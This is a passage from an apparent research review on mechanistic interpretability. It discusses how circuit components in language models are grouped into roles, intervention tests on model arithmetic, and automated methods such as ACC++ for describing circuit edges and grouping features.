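However, this saving was guaranteed, because Conmy and colleagues derived the edge list from the groups. A circuit found by automatic search may have many exceptions to any grouping. If a grouping correctly predicted 90% of the edges in CodeLlama's instruction circuit, listing the other 104 would take another 1,730 bits.

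Some evidence suggests that several heads can share a role. Lieberum and colleagues sorted 32 heads into only four groups in Chinchilla, a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 Small. But they grouped only heads that write directly to the output, and the earlier parts of the circuit may have many more roles. Multiple choice is also a different task from IOI, so these results can't show how the number of roles changes with model size.

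Components may also play the same roles in different tasks, which would make each new circuit easier to understand. Li and Subramani cite earlier work in which the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They caution that two tasks can share components without sharing a method, since some components are useful for almost every task.

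The main objection to counting roles is that the grouping needs justification, because researchers could get a low count by using broad labels. For example, Lieberum and colleagues suspect that one of the heads grouped as "correct letter heads" uses a different method from the others to find the right answer.

A head can also do different things on different prompts. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fall into clusters. In GPT-2 Small, the cluster depends strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it depends more on small changes in wording. The same heads receive different signals in different clusters, so a single diagram of the heads' roles could merge several mechanisms. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models again reused many of the same components but often sent language-specific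 signals between them.

Researchers can test whether a group of features makes sense by intervening on it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed right, which supports their account that the model computes a sum's last digit and its approximate size on separate paths.

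The changed digit is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 from 59 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. But the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

Suppressing a whole group of components shows that the group matters, but not that its members all do the same thing. To test that, a researcher could suppress them one at a time and check whether each has the same pattern of later effects. To compare models fairly, the researcher would also have to fix the grouping rule in advance and apply it to the same task in each model. Otherwise, a larger model could seem to have fewer roles only because the researcher grouped its components more loosely.

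### Automated explanations

If software can describe the edges and group the nodes, a person may never need to read the full circuit. Bhaskar et al. and Lieberum et al. both call for more automation.

Franco and colleagues automated how edges are described. In their method, ACC++, edges are signals that affect where a head attends. A language model is given texts in which a signal is strong and proposes a short description. A language model judge then tests whether the description fits those texts better than random ones. A signal counts as interpretable if the difference is statistically reliable.

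The next table shows the results for IOI. The last column assumes that the interpretable share applies evenly to a circuit of average size.

| Model | Average nodes | Average edges | Interpretable signals | Edges left without a reliable description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 | 154 | 63% | about 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 50% | about 74 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 31% | about 148 |

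Gemma's circuits have about 1.4 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small's, but about 2.6 times as many edges without a reliable description. Explaining the larger model with this method is therefore harder than the increase in edges alone would suggest. Paths are harder to explain than single edges, because a reader needs to understand every step. If each edge's chance of having a reliable description were independent of the others, about 25% of three-edge paths in GPT-2 Small would have a reliable description for every edge, compared with 3% in Gemma.

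Larger models don't always have larger circuits under ACC++. For gendered pronouns, the average circuit has 28 edges in GPT-2 Small and 7 in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ doesn't select circuits by a faithfulness target, so its counts are not comparable with those from Edge Pruning. A description passes the test if it is better than chance, so it may still be incomplete.

Other work automates the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues had tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They also generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports better results from giving a language model the feature descriptions and asking it to form the supernodes. The model's groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability.

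The same work tested the groups on questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a city's state and then that state's capital. The language model found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which step to look for. With an unfamiliar mechanism, they would have no known answer to check a plausible group against.

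*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* points out a related weakness, which is that automated feature labels often lack a causal test. Its method uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a small set of prompts about chosen concepts. The fixed rules make it easier to check why two features were grouped together, but someone still has to choose the concepts.

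Wu and Barez tested more directly whether a circuit is useful. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 Small showed a strong gender bias, they compared the most and least faithful of ten circuits. They used feature labels to find gender-related features in each circuit, then switched those features off. This reduced the model's bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the most faithful circuits and 0.23 for the least faithful. In terms of probability, however, even switching off features from the most faithful circuits lowered the average bias by only 0.063, from 0.542.
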